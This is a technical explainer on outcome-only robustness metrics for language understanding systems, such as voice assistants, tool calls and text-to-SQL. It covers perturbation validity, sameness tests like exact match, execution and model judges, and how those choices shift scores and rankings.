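# Robustness Scores for Language Understanding Based Only on Outcomes

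## Inputs, outcomes and the comparisons the scores rest on

A language understanding system turns an utterance into something a computer can act on, such as a label, a filled-in form, a database query or an answer. Its robustness is how well that result holds up when the wording changes in a way that should not matter, such as a typing error, a synonym or a word that a speech recogniser misheard. One family of scores measures robustness from the results alone. A tester runs the system on the original text and on the altered text, then checks whether the two results agree with each other and with the right answer.

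### One command and its parts

When someone says "set the thermostat to eighteen" to a voice assistant, speech recognition first converts the sound into words, and language understanding then works on those words. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), gives the standard vocabulary for this second step. The intent is the general task the user wants done, here changing a temperature. A slot is a named place for one detail of the task, here the temperature, with the value 18. A frame is the collection of slots that belongs to a task, though in evaluation the word usually covers both the intent and the slot values. Commercial assistants work in much the same way. In Amazon's developer documentation for Alexa, the request "set bedroom thermostat to twenty" becomes a SetTargetTemperature message with the value 20.0.

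Evaluations of such systems mostly use two metrics, accuracy and the F-score, which the textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* defines. Accuracy is the share of all items that the system gets right. Precision (P) is the share of items given a certain label that deserve it, and recall (R) is the share of items deserving that label that received it. The F-score combines precision and recall, usually as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. Testers commonly use accuracy for intents and the F-score for slots.

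A single prediction can do well on one metric and fail on another, so anyone comparing outcomes must first decide which outcome to measure. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of the request "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow", for which a system returns the right intent and destination but leaves out the date. The slots have a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, so an F1 of about 0.67, but the frame as a whole is wrong. Kuo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective Spoken Language Understanding Approach Leveraging Query-Adaptive Intent Detection*, tested a small language model on the 2,974 test commands of SLURP, a standard collection of requests to a home assistant. With their method for choosing examples to put in the prompt, the model named the right intent for 86.9% of the commands but returned exactly the right frame for only 56.6%.

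### Five items and three comparisons

The notation comes from Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023), in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding*. For every sample s in a test set they record two texts and three outcomes. The thermostat command fills them in as follows, if the recogniser mishears "eighteen" as "eighty":

| Item | Meaning | Example |
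|---|---|---|
| r(s) | the original text | set the thermostat to eighteen |
| h(s) | the perturbed text | set the thermostat to eighty |
| e(s) | the expected outcome, as the dataset gives it | set temperature, 18 |
| b(s) | the outcome before: what the system returns for r(s) | set temperature, 18 |
| a(s) | the outcome after: what the system returns for h(s) | set temperature, 80 |

Kubis and colleagues were studying speech recognition errors, so they made h(s) by back transcription, which turns the text into synthetic speech and then back into text. The definitions don't depend on this method, and h(s) can also come from a program that inserts typing errors or a person who writes paraphrases. The expected outcome requires no extra labelling, since any labelled test set already contains it. However, both texts share one e(s), so using the scores means assuming that the perturbation doesn't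 change the right answer.

Three comparisons follow:

- b = e: the system was right on the original text.
- a = e: the system was right on the perturbed text.
- a = b: the system returned the same outcome both times.

In the thermostat example, the first holds and the other two fail. The scores use the texts themselves only to check that the perturbation changed something. If h(s) and r(s) are identical, it did not, and the sample doesn't test robustness.

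The three comparisons overlap. The two outcomes must be equal if both match the expected outcome, and must differ if only one does. The comparison a = b therefore adds information only when the system is wrong both times, because two wrong outcomes may be the same or different. Only five of the eight combinations of results can occur. However, a = b is the only comparison that needs no expected outcome, so a tester can compute it on unlabelled text, such as a log of real requests.

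### What representation-independent means

Kubis and colleagues note that their criteria assume no particular semantic representation of the utterance. Any kind of outcome will do as long as someone can judge whether two of them are the same. Put more exactly, one could replace every distinct outcome with an arbitrary code number, the same number wherever that outcome appears, and every score would come out unchanged. The thermostat command shows how the procedure carries over from one kind of system to another:

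| Kind of outcome | For "eighteen" | For "eighty" | a = b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label (intent only) | SetTemperature | SetTemperature | yes |
| Frame | SetTemperature, value 18 | SetTemperature, value 80 | no |
| Tool call | thermostat.set_temperature(18) | thermostat.set_temperature(80) | no |
| SQL query | UPDATE thermostat SET target = 18 | UPDATE thermostat SET target = 80 | no |
| Free-text answer | "The thermostat is now at 18." | "The thermostat is now at 80." | no |

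In the first row, a tester who treats the intent alone as the outcome will record no change, even though the room heats up to eighty degrees.

Current papers use all of these kinds. *PEC-Home* (2026) turns requests to a smart home into calls such as study_room.air_conditioner.set_temperature(23). *HomeBench* (2025) does the same and adds an outcome called error_input for commands that the house cannot carry out, such as setting a humidifier in a study that has none. Such a refusal needs no special treatment because, like any other outcome, it either matches or does not. *GLARE* (2026) turns plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. *LANTERN* (2026) perturbs both multiple-choice questions and questions that call for free-text answers.

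Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in their survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, that the usual definition of robustness works well for a fixed set of labels but much less well for generated text, because it needs a reliable way to relate the model's text to the reference text when both are open-ended. The outcome-only method still faces this difficulty, but only in the single judgement of whether texts count as the same or different. The later steps are the same as for class labels.

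### What is gained and lost by ignoring the inside

Many other methods use information from inside the system, such as its embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent text), the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or its gradients (which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output). Wang and colleagues cover attacks that alter the embeddings directly and others that use access to the model to find the edits most likely to mislead it.

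Testing that uses only outcomes requires no access to a system's internals, which matters when a vendor keeps them private. It also allows comparisons between systems with nothing in common internally. *GLARE* compares a fine-tuned language model with nine billion parameters to a set of handwritten text patterns, which have no embeddings, probabilities or gradients. On 500 test questions with spelling errors such as "kitchn", the model had a match rate of 79.6% and the patterns 48.7%. The systems can also use different formats. The intents in Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* look nothing like Amazon's messages, but the same three comparisons would work for both assistants.

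The main information lost is how far a wrong output is from the right one. The Home Assistant intent that sets a humidifier takes a whole number from 0 to 100. If the right value is 45, then returning 46, returning 90 and returning an instruction to close the blinds are all equally wrong. Kubis and colleagues ran into this problem with slots. They suspected that counting a whole sample as wrong because of a single slot value may be too strict, and left finer measures for later work. Scoring the intent and each slot as separate outcomes partly fixes the problem, but 46 and 90 would still count as equally wrong.

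Scores based only on outcomes also ignore the model's confidence. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.51 and the answer stays the same, the method records no change, although the next typing error might well change the answer. Outcomes don't reveal causes either. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which traces the effect of typing errors, shuffled words and other corruptions through the components of language models, points out that two perturbations can change the generated text by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the computation. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to repair a model, but it probably matters much less to someone choosing between two finished systems.

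### Robustness and accuracy

Accuracy is how often a system is right. Robustness concerns whether a harmless change of wording alters its output. A system can have either without the other. A program that responds to every request by setting the thermostat to 18 is perfectly stable but almost always wrong. *GLARE* calls one case of apparent robustness "merely deafness to syntax", and this program would be an extreme example.

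High accuracy on clean text does not guarantee stability either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on naming the intent. On MASSIVE, a dataset of assistant commands derived from SLURP, Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean text, at 71.8%, but under typing errors it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3 points. That result rests on one random draw of typing errors, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. More broadly, Romanou and colleagues (2026), whose results *perturber* (2026) summarises, found that a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

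Both studies compare accuracy on clean text with accuracy on perturbed text. That is much better than looking at clean accuracy alone, but it can still miss most of what happened. Here are two invented systems on four commands, with wrong outcomes in italics:

| Expected outcome | System A before | System A after | System B before | System B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 | *thermostat to 80* | thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 |
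| hall light off | hall light off | hall light off | hall light off | *hall light on* |
| alarm at 6:00 | alarm at 6:00 | alarm at 6:00 | alarm at 6:00 | *timer for 6 minutes* |
| play jazz | *play podcast* | *play podcast* | *play podcast* | play jazz |

Both systems get three of the four commands right before the perturbation and two after it. Accuracy falls from 75% to 50% for each, so the difference (25 percentage points) and the ratio (two thirds) are the same for both. Yet only one outcome changes for system A, which fails a command it used to get right. Three outcomes change for system B, which fails two commands it used to get right but happens to get the jazz request right the second time, cancelling one of those failures in the total.

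Kubis and colleagues object to the common practice of subtracting one accuracy from the other, because gains offset losses in the result. A change from one wrong outcome to another also leaves the difference unchanged, even though it may disrupt the software that receives the outcome next.

Switching to the F-score makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose another system answers the jazz request with a podcast before the perturbation and an audiobook after it. The user is no better or worse served, but the podcast label's precision rises because it has one fewer false alarm, and the audiobook label's precision falls. When changes like these are averaged over dozens of labels, nobody can trace the resulting score back to particular failures.

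### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have long judged systems by their visible behaviour under bad input. The IEEE's 1990 glossary defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment is stressful. In the 1990s, the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University, which introduced the term "robustness testing", tested operating systems through their programming interface and crashed some of them completely. A crash is easy to detect, but a language system given input with a typing error usually still returns plausible output, so a tester has to know what it should have returned.

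Researchers in language processing supplied that part by altering inputs whose right answers they already knew. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes Jia and Liang (2017), who added a distracting sentence to the end of a passage and asked the system the same question again, and Belinkov and Bisk (2018), who fed misspelled text to translation models. The survey covers such work with one definition of robustness, the expected share of altered inputs x′ for which the model's prediction f(x′) equals the right label y′. In the notation above, this is the share of samples with a = e, and it does not use b, the outcome before the alteration.

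Kubis and colleagues describe adversarial testing as a search for inputs that make a model perform worse. Their criteria, which compare outcomes sample by sample, also cover inputs that change the outcome in other ways, such as from wrong to right. The tester decides whether such a change should count against the system.

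## Whether the right answer survives the perturbation

Using e(s) for both texts assumes that the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. A score that only compares the two outcomes, without using e(s), also depends on this assumption, because a system should change its outcome when the right answer changes.

Suppose the original command is "wake me at six on weekdays" and a paraphrasing program turns it into "wake me at six every day". A system that understands both will set a weekday alarm for the first and a daily alarm for the second. The second outcome doesn't match e(s), so the tester records a change from correct to incorrect, written C→I, although the system carried out both commands correctly. A system that overlooks "every day" and sets a weekday alarm both times is scored as stable.

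Whether a perturbation is valid depends on what the tester counts as the outcome. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines an edit as semantics-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. By that definition, the alarm paraphrase is valid when the outcome is the intent alone, since both commands ask for an alarm, but not when the outcome is the whole frame.

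### Relations in place of known answers

Software testers have worked with this kind of assumption since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. They use it for programs whose correct output is hard to obtain. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but does know that sin(π − x) = sin x, and can run the program on both inputs and compare. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a metamorphic relation as an implication:

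R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system, R_i is a relation between inputs, and R_o is the relation that should then hold between outputs. For a paraphrase, R_i is "h(s) means the same as r(s)" and R_o is a(s) = b(s). The system fails the test if R_i holds and R_o does not. The formula does not include the expected outcome.

A violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. When the relation holds, both outputs may still be wrong. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using labelled data so that they could also check the output for the original text. In about 27% of tests, the relation held although that output was wrong. In about 11%, the relation failed although that output was right, so testing the original text alone would have missed the failure.

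### Relations that expect a change

The same study collected 191 relations from 44 papers. Most expect equivalent outputs, and the next largest group expects different ones. The thermostat command can illustrate both:

| New text | What should happen to the outcome | Right outcome for the new text |
|---|---|---|
| set the thermostat to 18 | stays the same | set temperature, 18 |
| set the thermostat to twenty | value changes to 20 | set temperature, 20 |
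| don't set the thermostat to eighteen | changes | the relation doesn't determine it |

In the second row, the tester must judge the perturbed text against a new expected outcome, e′(s), instead of e(s). C→I then means b(s) = e(s) and a(s) ≠ e′(s). The comparison a(s) = b(s) is no longer a useful measure of stability, because a system that sets a timer for 18 minutes and then one for 20 minutes has made the same mistake twice but produced different outcomes. In the third row, a system that responded by playing jazz would satisfy the relation, so someone must write down e′(s) before the tester can score correctness.

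Tests in which the right outcome changes catch failures that the other tests miss. A program that always sets the thermostat to 18 passes every test in which the right outcome stays at 18, but fails when the command says 20. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which tests language models used as graders, therefore includes both rewrites that should reverse the grader's verdict and paraphrases that should not. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has a model change one value on which an answer depends, in every passage that mentions it, and record the claim before and after the change, which supplies e′(s).

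The danger with these relations is that an edit changes too little. *FaithformBench* (2026) used a language model to invalidate steps in mathematical arguments, and a panel of three models judged 2.2% of 12,784 steps still valid afterwards.

### What each kind of perturbation puts at risk

**Typing errors** are mostly harmless in long words but dangerous in short or critical ones. A reader can repair "thermostst" but can't tell that "81" should have been "18". Romanou and colleagues keep typing errors out of equations for this reason. The few invalid edits that their model judge found involved errors such as a broken "greater than" or a missing "of" or "to" between two quantities. The risk is probably higher for commands to an assistant, which are shorter than exam questions and give a reader less context for repairs. Heavier corruption also raises the risk. The severity of the corruption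 may differ from what was requested, so *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) classifies each test by its measured severity.

Changing **casing and punctuation** rarely changes the right answer. Exceptions include changing "US" to "us" or removing the decimal point from 18.5. The size of a system's drop in score doesn't show whether a perturbation changed the right answer. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, removing punctuation had a negligible effect on the models. In *NATURE*, Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021) added or removed a final punctuation mark in voice commands, and the share of completely correct frames from one older system fell from 80.6% to 26.6%. This edit didn't change the meaning of the commands either, so the drop was due to a fault in the older system.

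**Paraphrases** are riskier because they replace the words that express the request. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues had a language model propose synonyms in context, and one of their examples turns "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" into "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist", which changes the intent from adding a song to playing one. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a smaller error, in which an answer option named two terms, as the question required, but the paraphrase replaced them with a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows.

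**Added irrelevant text** leaves the right answer unchanged only if it really is irrelevant. Fillers such as "okay so" at the start of a command don't change its meaning. However, the closing fillers in *NATURE* include "right now", which a system that schedules heating could reasonably treat as a time.

**Speech errors** often replace a word with another real word, so the result can look like a valid command with a different meaning. They also raise a separate question, discussed below, about whose robustness the score measures.

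### How testers check, and how often perturbations fail

The easiest check is a rule that bans certain edits, such as changes to numbers, names and negations. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives human reviewers a longer list that also includes changes of modality ("must" to "may"), reversed comparisons, and swapped subjects and objects. The reviewers correct faulty paraphrases instead of discarding them, so the test set keeps its original composition.

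Similarity scores are a poor substitute for checking whether the right answer survives. According to *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Morris and colleagues found that 38% of automatically generated perturbations changed the meaning despite high similarity. For example, "eighteen" and "eighty" would probably get a high similarity score even though they are different numbers.

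An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, apply one in both directions and keep the lower value:

M(x, x′) = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x))

They accept the edit only if M exceeds a threshold. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, because "the bedroom thermostat is at eighteen" entails "a thermostat is at eighteen", but the second sentence omits the room. A further check rejects edits that make the text much less fluent. Chen and Besenk report that human annotators mostly agreed with the edits these checks accepted. Even so, one of their illustrative edits, with a score of 0.65, turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A sentiment classifier that switched from positive to negative on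 this edit would arguably be correct.

Many testers now use a language model to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) passes its machine-written paraphrases to a second, strict judge because some drift in meaning. Judges sometimes accept paraphrases that change the meaning and sometimes reject ones that keep it. *SPARTA* (2025) compared a model judge with 310 hand-labelled pairs. The judge's main error was accepting false paraphrases, mostly among pairs it had given its top score. The judge in *perturber* accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The judges in *FaithformBench*, however, were stricter than the human reviewer in seven of nine disagreements.

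Human review is the usual standard, provided that reviewers judge whether the right answer stayed the same. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) collected 4,800 ratings of how fluent edits were and how well they preserved meaning, but notes that such ratings are only indirect evidence that the label survives. *EST-PRM* (2026) used a more direct check, in which three annotators who knew neither the type of edit nor the scores judged whether 500 altered mathematical solutions kept their answers and valid reasoning.

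The measured rates vary widely:

| Study | Perturbation | Who judged | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | typing errors; dropped, merged and split words | GPT-5 | 0.2% |
| *EST-PRM* | solutions inflated with extra steps | three annotators | 3.6% |
| Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues | fillers, synonyms and sound-alike words in commands | two groups of seven researchers | 11.0% and 14.1% (intent) |
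| *perturber* | word-level edits | Llama-3.3-70B | 26% |

The first and last rows cover similar edits, yet their rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The judges answered different questions, one about the expected answer and the other about meaning in general, and *perturber* used only a handful of input texts. The 0.2% may also be too low. Romanou and colleagues report that their human annotators agreed with GPT-5 in 94.0% of cases and with one another in 89.2%. If these figures refer to the plain yes-or-no question, people rejected roughly 6% of the edits, because GPT-5 rejected so few that nearly all the disagreements must be over edits it accepted.

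The figures for voice commands are the most relevant here, but they include ordinary disagreement about labels. The same researchers found the intent unreasonable for about 2.5% of unaltered commands, so the perturbations probably account for roughly 9 to 12 percentage points.

### What 5% invalid perturbations do to the count

Suppose a tester perturbs 1,000 commands, and 50 of the perturbations change the right answer without anyone noticing. System A is robust and detects small changes in wording, while System B is less robust and tends to miss them.

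| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| C→I among the 950 valid perturbations | 19 (2%) | 38 (4%) |
| Counted as C→I among the 50 invalid ones | 45 | 20 |
| Total counted as C→I | 64 | 58 |
| Reported share | 6.4% | 5.8% |

System A's reported share is more than three times its true one, and the less robust system comes out ahead. In general, let v be the share of invalid perturbations, c the true C→I share among valid ones, and q the share of invalid ones that the tester counts as C→I. Then:

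reported share = (1 − v)c + vq = c + v(q − c)

The bias is v(q − c), which cannot exceed v. With 5% invalid perturbations, a fragile system with c = 30% and q = 90% would get a reported share of 33%. That error hardly matters, but the same 5% makes a comparison between two good systems unreliable.

Invalid perturbations make up 5% of the test set here, but 70% of the failures recorded for system A and 34% of those for system B. Cho and colleagues saw a similar concentration when they checked 967 violations by hand. Only 62% were real faults, and the most common cause of false alarms was an input edit that had changed too much or too little. Of the false alarms caused by faulty edits, 46% recurred in all ten runs, so rerunning the model doesn't remove them.

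Searching for harmful edits makes the problem worse. For its hardest test set, *NATURE* picks the variant of each command that leaves a classifier least confident in the original label, which favors variants that have changed the intent.

The concentration also reduces the amount of checking needed. Reviewers can check just the recorded C→I samples, at most 122 in this example, and remove the false ones. They should not know which system produced each failure, or they may excuse failures by the system they favour.

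### When the text has lost the request

In the earlier command, the recogniser mishears "eighteen" as "eighty". The user still wants 18 degrees, so e(s) matches that intention. But the understanding model receives only the text, which contains "eighty". If the model returns 80, the tester records C→I.

This is the correct verdict on the recogniser and the understanding model together. The room overheats whichever component is to blame, and a company deciding whether to ship a voice assistant or replace its recogniser needs to know how often such failures happen. Kubis and colleagues recommend one of their scores for tracking how the two perform together as the recogniser changes between versions.

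An outcome-only score can be unfair to the understanding model because some recognition errors remove information the model needs. Others leave enough context for a repair. A good model should cope with "set the thermos tat to eighteen", and if "eighteen" is misheard as "eighty", it might reasonably query a request for 80 degrees Celsius in a bedroom. In Fahrenheit, however, 80 is an ordinary setting, and nothing in the text reveals the mistake. A model trained to return 18 there would score better on this sample but return the wrong setting for every user who wants 80. The unfairness is greatest when two understanding models receive text from different recognisers, because the one with the worse recogniser gets more requests that it cannot recover. If both receive the same transcripts, they lose the same information, so comparing their scores is much safer than relying on either score alone.

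Synthetic speech is another possible source of error. Kubis and colleagues had an annotator listen to samples whose text had changed in back transcription. The audio was closer to the new text than to the original in 19 of 121 cases for one synthetic voice and 16 of 115 for another. In those cases the recogniser may have accurately transcribed a badly spoken command.

A tester can separate the two questions by asking someone who sees only the transcript to write down the outcome it calls for. Comparing a(s) with the original e(s) then measures the whole chain from speech to outcome, and comparing it with the new outcome measures the understanding model. If the transcript reads "eighty", an answer of 80 is wrong by the first comparison and right by the second. Only transcripts that differ from the original text need this extra label.

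## Deciding whether two outcomes are the same

The comparisons b = e, a = e and a = b all use one rule, the test of sameness, which takes two outcomes and returns "same" or "different". Only this rule depends on what the outcomes look like, but its errors affect every score. If it returns "different" for two correct outcomes, the tester may record a C→I change that never happened. If it returns "same" for two outcomes that differ, the tester misses a change.

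### Labels, frames and standard forms

Two class labels count as the same outcome if they are identical. This comparison can hardly go wrong, but the set of labels can cause errors. Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, in *Center for Artificial Intelligence Challenge on Conversational AI Correctness*, describe a 2023 competition whose data cover 186 intents, including SetTemperatureToValueOnDevice. If such a set also contained SetTemperature, a system could switch between the two labels without any effect on the room, and the tester would still record a change.

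Exact match of a whole frame requires the same intent, the same slots and the same value in each slot. It rarely treats different outcomes as the same, but it often treats equivalent outcomes as different because a value can be written in several ways. For one thermostat command in the competition, the expected value is the string "82 degrees fahrenheit", so a system that returns "82 fahrenheit" fails.

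Perturbations make this worse, since they often change the spelling. Kubis and colleagues found that "10" in place of "ten" and "4" in place of "four" were among the most frequent differences after back transcription. A slot model that copies words from the text will then return "10" where the dataset expects "ten", and exact match will count this harmless difference as a C→I change. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) reports that when a model had chosen the right function but exact match rejected an argument, 50.2% of the errors were correct values in different words and only 6.8% were simply wrong values.

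Normalisation reduces these errors by rewriting each outcome into a standard form before comparing. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives a typical pair that needs it, in which one query selects employees who are in sales and active, and the other selects employees who are active and in sales. *OptiSQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles such pairs by putting AND conditions into a fixed order and standardising spaces and the case of SQL keywords.

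Each further rule may erase a difference that matters. *UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to score tool calls, with instructions to treat "10.0" and "10" as equal and to ignore case in text values. Ignoring case is usually sensible, but one database in BIRD, a benchmark of questions with SQL answers, stores an account holder's role as OWNER, and a query for "owner" matches no records. A metric used with Spider, an older benchmark of the same kind, ignores constants altogether, so it would treat the queries that set the thermostat to 18 and to 80 as the same.

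### Running the queries

A tester can avoid most issues of spelling and order by running the system's query and the expected query and comparing their results. Execution accuracy, the usual metric for SQL, is the share of questions for which the two queries return the same result on the benchmark's database.

The weakness of this test is that different queries can return the same result by coincidence. For the question "Which rooms are warmer than 18 degrees?", queries using "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" return the same list unless some room is at exactly 18. Empty results are even less informative. Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, found a Spider question about Alton airport whose expected query returns nothing because the database stores the name with a trailing space. Any other query that returns nothing therefore counts as correct. About 7% of Spider's expected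 queries return nothing on its own databases.

Using several databases with the same structure but different contents makes coincidences less likely. If f(x, D) is the result of running query x on database D, then:

x and y are the same if f(x, D) = f(y, D) for every D in the suite

Adding a database to the suite can change a verdict from "same" to "different" but never the reverse. Habibollah and Rafiei add one database per question. A language model writes the database from the question and the table structure, without seeing the expected query, and a critic sends it back for up to three revisions. A system's query counts as correct only if its result matches the expected query's result on both the original database and the new one.

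With this requirement, accuracy on BIRD fell by 6–9 percentage points. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the databases, the best of five systems fell from 72.1% to 65.8% and the second best from 71.1% to 62.0%, which widened the gap between them from 1 point to 3.8. On Spider, C3 went from a quarter of a point ahead of Graphix to 2.3 points behind it.

Coincidental agreement explains much of the drop, but probably not all of it. On about 18% of the BIRD questions, the expected query returned nothing on the new database. One such query looked up a set of playing cards through a table for which the model had generated no set codes, although another table contained them. A system that sensibly used the other table would fail the test. Some answers will also agree by coincidence on both databases, so the true number of coincidental agreements could be higher.

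The quality of the extra database also matters. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote it without first selecting relevant tables or revising the result, accuracy on BIRD fell by only 2.6 to 3.9 points. The expected query returned nothing on 31% of those databases, where a wrong query can easily match it by also returning nothing.

No test of sameness can correct a wrong expected outcome. Dave and colleagues cite expert audits that found annotation errors in more than half of the examined questions from subsets of BIRD and Spider 2.0. Such errors distort the comparisons with the expected outcome, a = e and b = e, but do not affect a = b.

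### Model judges for free text

Free-text answers have no standard form and cannot be executed, so testers often ask a language model whether two of them are the same. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) puts the question with a yes-or-no answer and computes

P(same) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the probabilities of the model's first word. Answers can share a group if this value is at least ½.

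*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two errors a judge can make. It may split answers that mean the same, which exaggerates disagreement, or merge answers that differ, which hides it. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit of an entailment model that grouped short factual answers, in which 94% of the grouping was correct. Most of the errors were splits between differently worded refusals. In a robustness test, this error would make a system that wrongly refuses both times appear to have moved from one wrong outcome to another. Accuracy is probably below 94% for longer answers, because they give a judge more to misread.

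Judges are also useful for tool calls whose arguments contain free text. The instructions in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) give "NYC" and "New York" as an example of equivalent values. To stop the judge from accepting any plausible-looking call, *PluginEval* (2026) makes it compare the system's call with a human-verified one and forbids it to add its own requirements. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found that, without an expected value, judges accept correct arguments at different rates depending on how the value follows from the conversation or the function's definition.

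These safeguards help with b = e and a = e, but a = b compares two outputs of the system, and both may be wrong. A judge that treats one of them as the verified answer may give a different verdict when the tester swaps them. Before relying on a judge, a tester should therefore check its verdicts by hand on pairs of wrong outcomes as well as on pairs that include the right one.

### How the choice changes a ranking

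In the 2023 competition, Kubis and colleagues ranked systems by whole-frame exact match, which required the right domain (a broad area such as email), the right intent and every slot to be right. Their own baseline named the intent correctly more often than any other entry but came third:

| System | Intent accuracy | Slot score | Whole-frame exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (mBART) | 0.916 | 0.872 | 0.754 |
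| Second place (Flan-T5) | 0.922 | 0.805 | 0.689 |
| Official baseline (XLM-RoBERTa) | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.682 |

The baseline used separate models for intents and slots, while the winner generated the whole frame with one model. Much of the baseline's loss came from commands for sending email, where it had trouble with the slots. For one email-sending intent, with 766 commands, its exact match was 0.756 below the winner's.

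The ranking also depended on the language. On English commands, the baseline had the best exact match, at 0.686 compared with the winner's 0.569. The winner had particular trouble with English number words such as "hundred" and "eight". All these figures are accuracies, but robustness scores use the same comparisons with e(s), so whether a tester compares intents or frames can change which system looks more robust.

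### Why the test must be transitive

A test is transitive if, whenever x matches y and y matches z, x also matches z. It is symmetric if the order of the two outcomes doesn't matter. The sorting into kinds of change depends on both properties, which together leave only five of the eight combinations of results possible.

A tolerance breaks the rule. Suppose a tester treats temperatures within one degree of each other as the same:

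| e | b | a | b = e | a = e | a = b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17 | 19 | yes | yes | no | correct both times, but not stable |
| 18 | 19 | 20 | yes | no | yes | C→I, but also stable |
| 18 | 20 | 19 | no | yes | yes | I→C, but also stable |

The first sample belongs to none of the five groups. It would still lower R1, the share of stable outcomes among samples that the system got right on the original text, even though the system was right both times. In the second row, the system goes from right to wrong, but the sample raises R1.

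Reasonable-looking rules can hide tolerances. *UniACE* lets a call omit optional parameters that aren't critical. Suppose the expected call sets an air conditioner's fan to low, the outcome before omits the fan speed, and the outcome after sets it to high. The outcome before matches both the expected call and the outcome after, but those two don't match each other, as in the second row of the table. Filling in the default fan speed before the comparison would solve the problem.

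Model judges can fail in the same way. If the expected answer is "about 18 degrees", a judge may accept both "17.6 degrees" and "18.4 degrees" but decide that these two differ. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally defines this failure for judges that compare the quality of answers: x ties with y, y ties with z, but x and z don't tie. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), earlier researchers traced 85–90% of transitivity violations to ties and found that consistency didn't rise steadily with a judge's capability. Swapping the order of the two answers can also reverse a verdict, which breaks symmetry. These findings concern equal quality, not equal meaning, so they don't show how often a judge of sameness fails, but they do suggest that a stronger model won't necessarily fix the problem.

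Label identity, normalisation and execution are transitive by construction because they all compute something from each outcome separately and then check whether the two results are identical. Rounding temperatures to whole degrees works this way too, but it creates sharp cutoffs, so 17.6 and 18.4 count as the same while 18.4 and 18.6 count as different.

For tests that judge pairs, one remedy is to sort the outcomes into groups. *Propaganda AI* (2025) groups the first answer with every later answer that matches it in both directions, then repeats this with the next unassigned answer. Each answer belongs to exactly one group, but the groups can depend on the order of the answers. With the one-degree tolerance, starting from 18 puts 17, 18 and 19 together, while starting from 17 leaves 19 on its own.

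In a labelled test set, each sample has an expected outcome e, and the tester compares a and b with e first. If both match, the sample is stable correct, and if only one does, it is C→I or I→C. The tester needs to compare a with b only when both are wrong. This order puts every sample in exactly one group, even if the comparison uses a tolerance or an inconsistent judge. The method doesn't work for unlabelled text, and the judge may still be wrong in individual cases.

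### What a looser test does to the scores

One test is looser than another if it returns "same" for every pair that the other does, and for some other pairs as well. Comparing intents is looser than comparing whole frames, and comparing query results on one database is looser than comparing them on that database and a second one.

A looser test for whether two outcomes are the same can't lower R123, the share of stable outcomes among all samples whose text changed. The set of samples over which a score is computed is its domain, D. For R123, D depends only on the texts, so the choice of test doesn't change it. A looser test can add stable samples but can't remove any.

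R1 behaves differently because its domain includes only samples with b = e. A looser test accepts more outcomes as correct on the original text and so admits new samples, which may turn out to be unstable. Two commands are enough to show the effect:

| Expected | Before | After | Comparing whole frames | Comparing intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 | stable correct | stable correct |
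| alarm at 6:00 | alarm at 7:00 | timer for 6 minutes | I→I, outside the domain of R1 | C→I, inside the domain of R1 |
| **R1** | | | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| **R123** | | | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |

R1 falls by half between the two columns even though the outcomes are identical. The alarm at 7:00 has the right intent but the wrong frame, so it counts as correct, and therefore as something the system could lose, only under the looser test.

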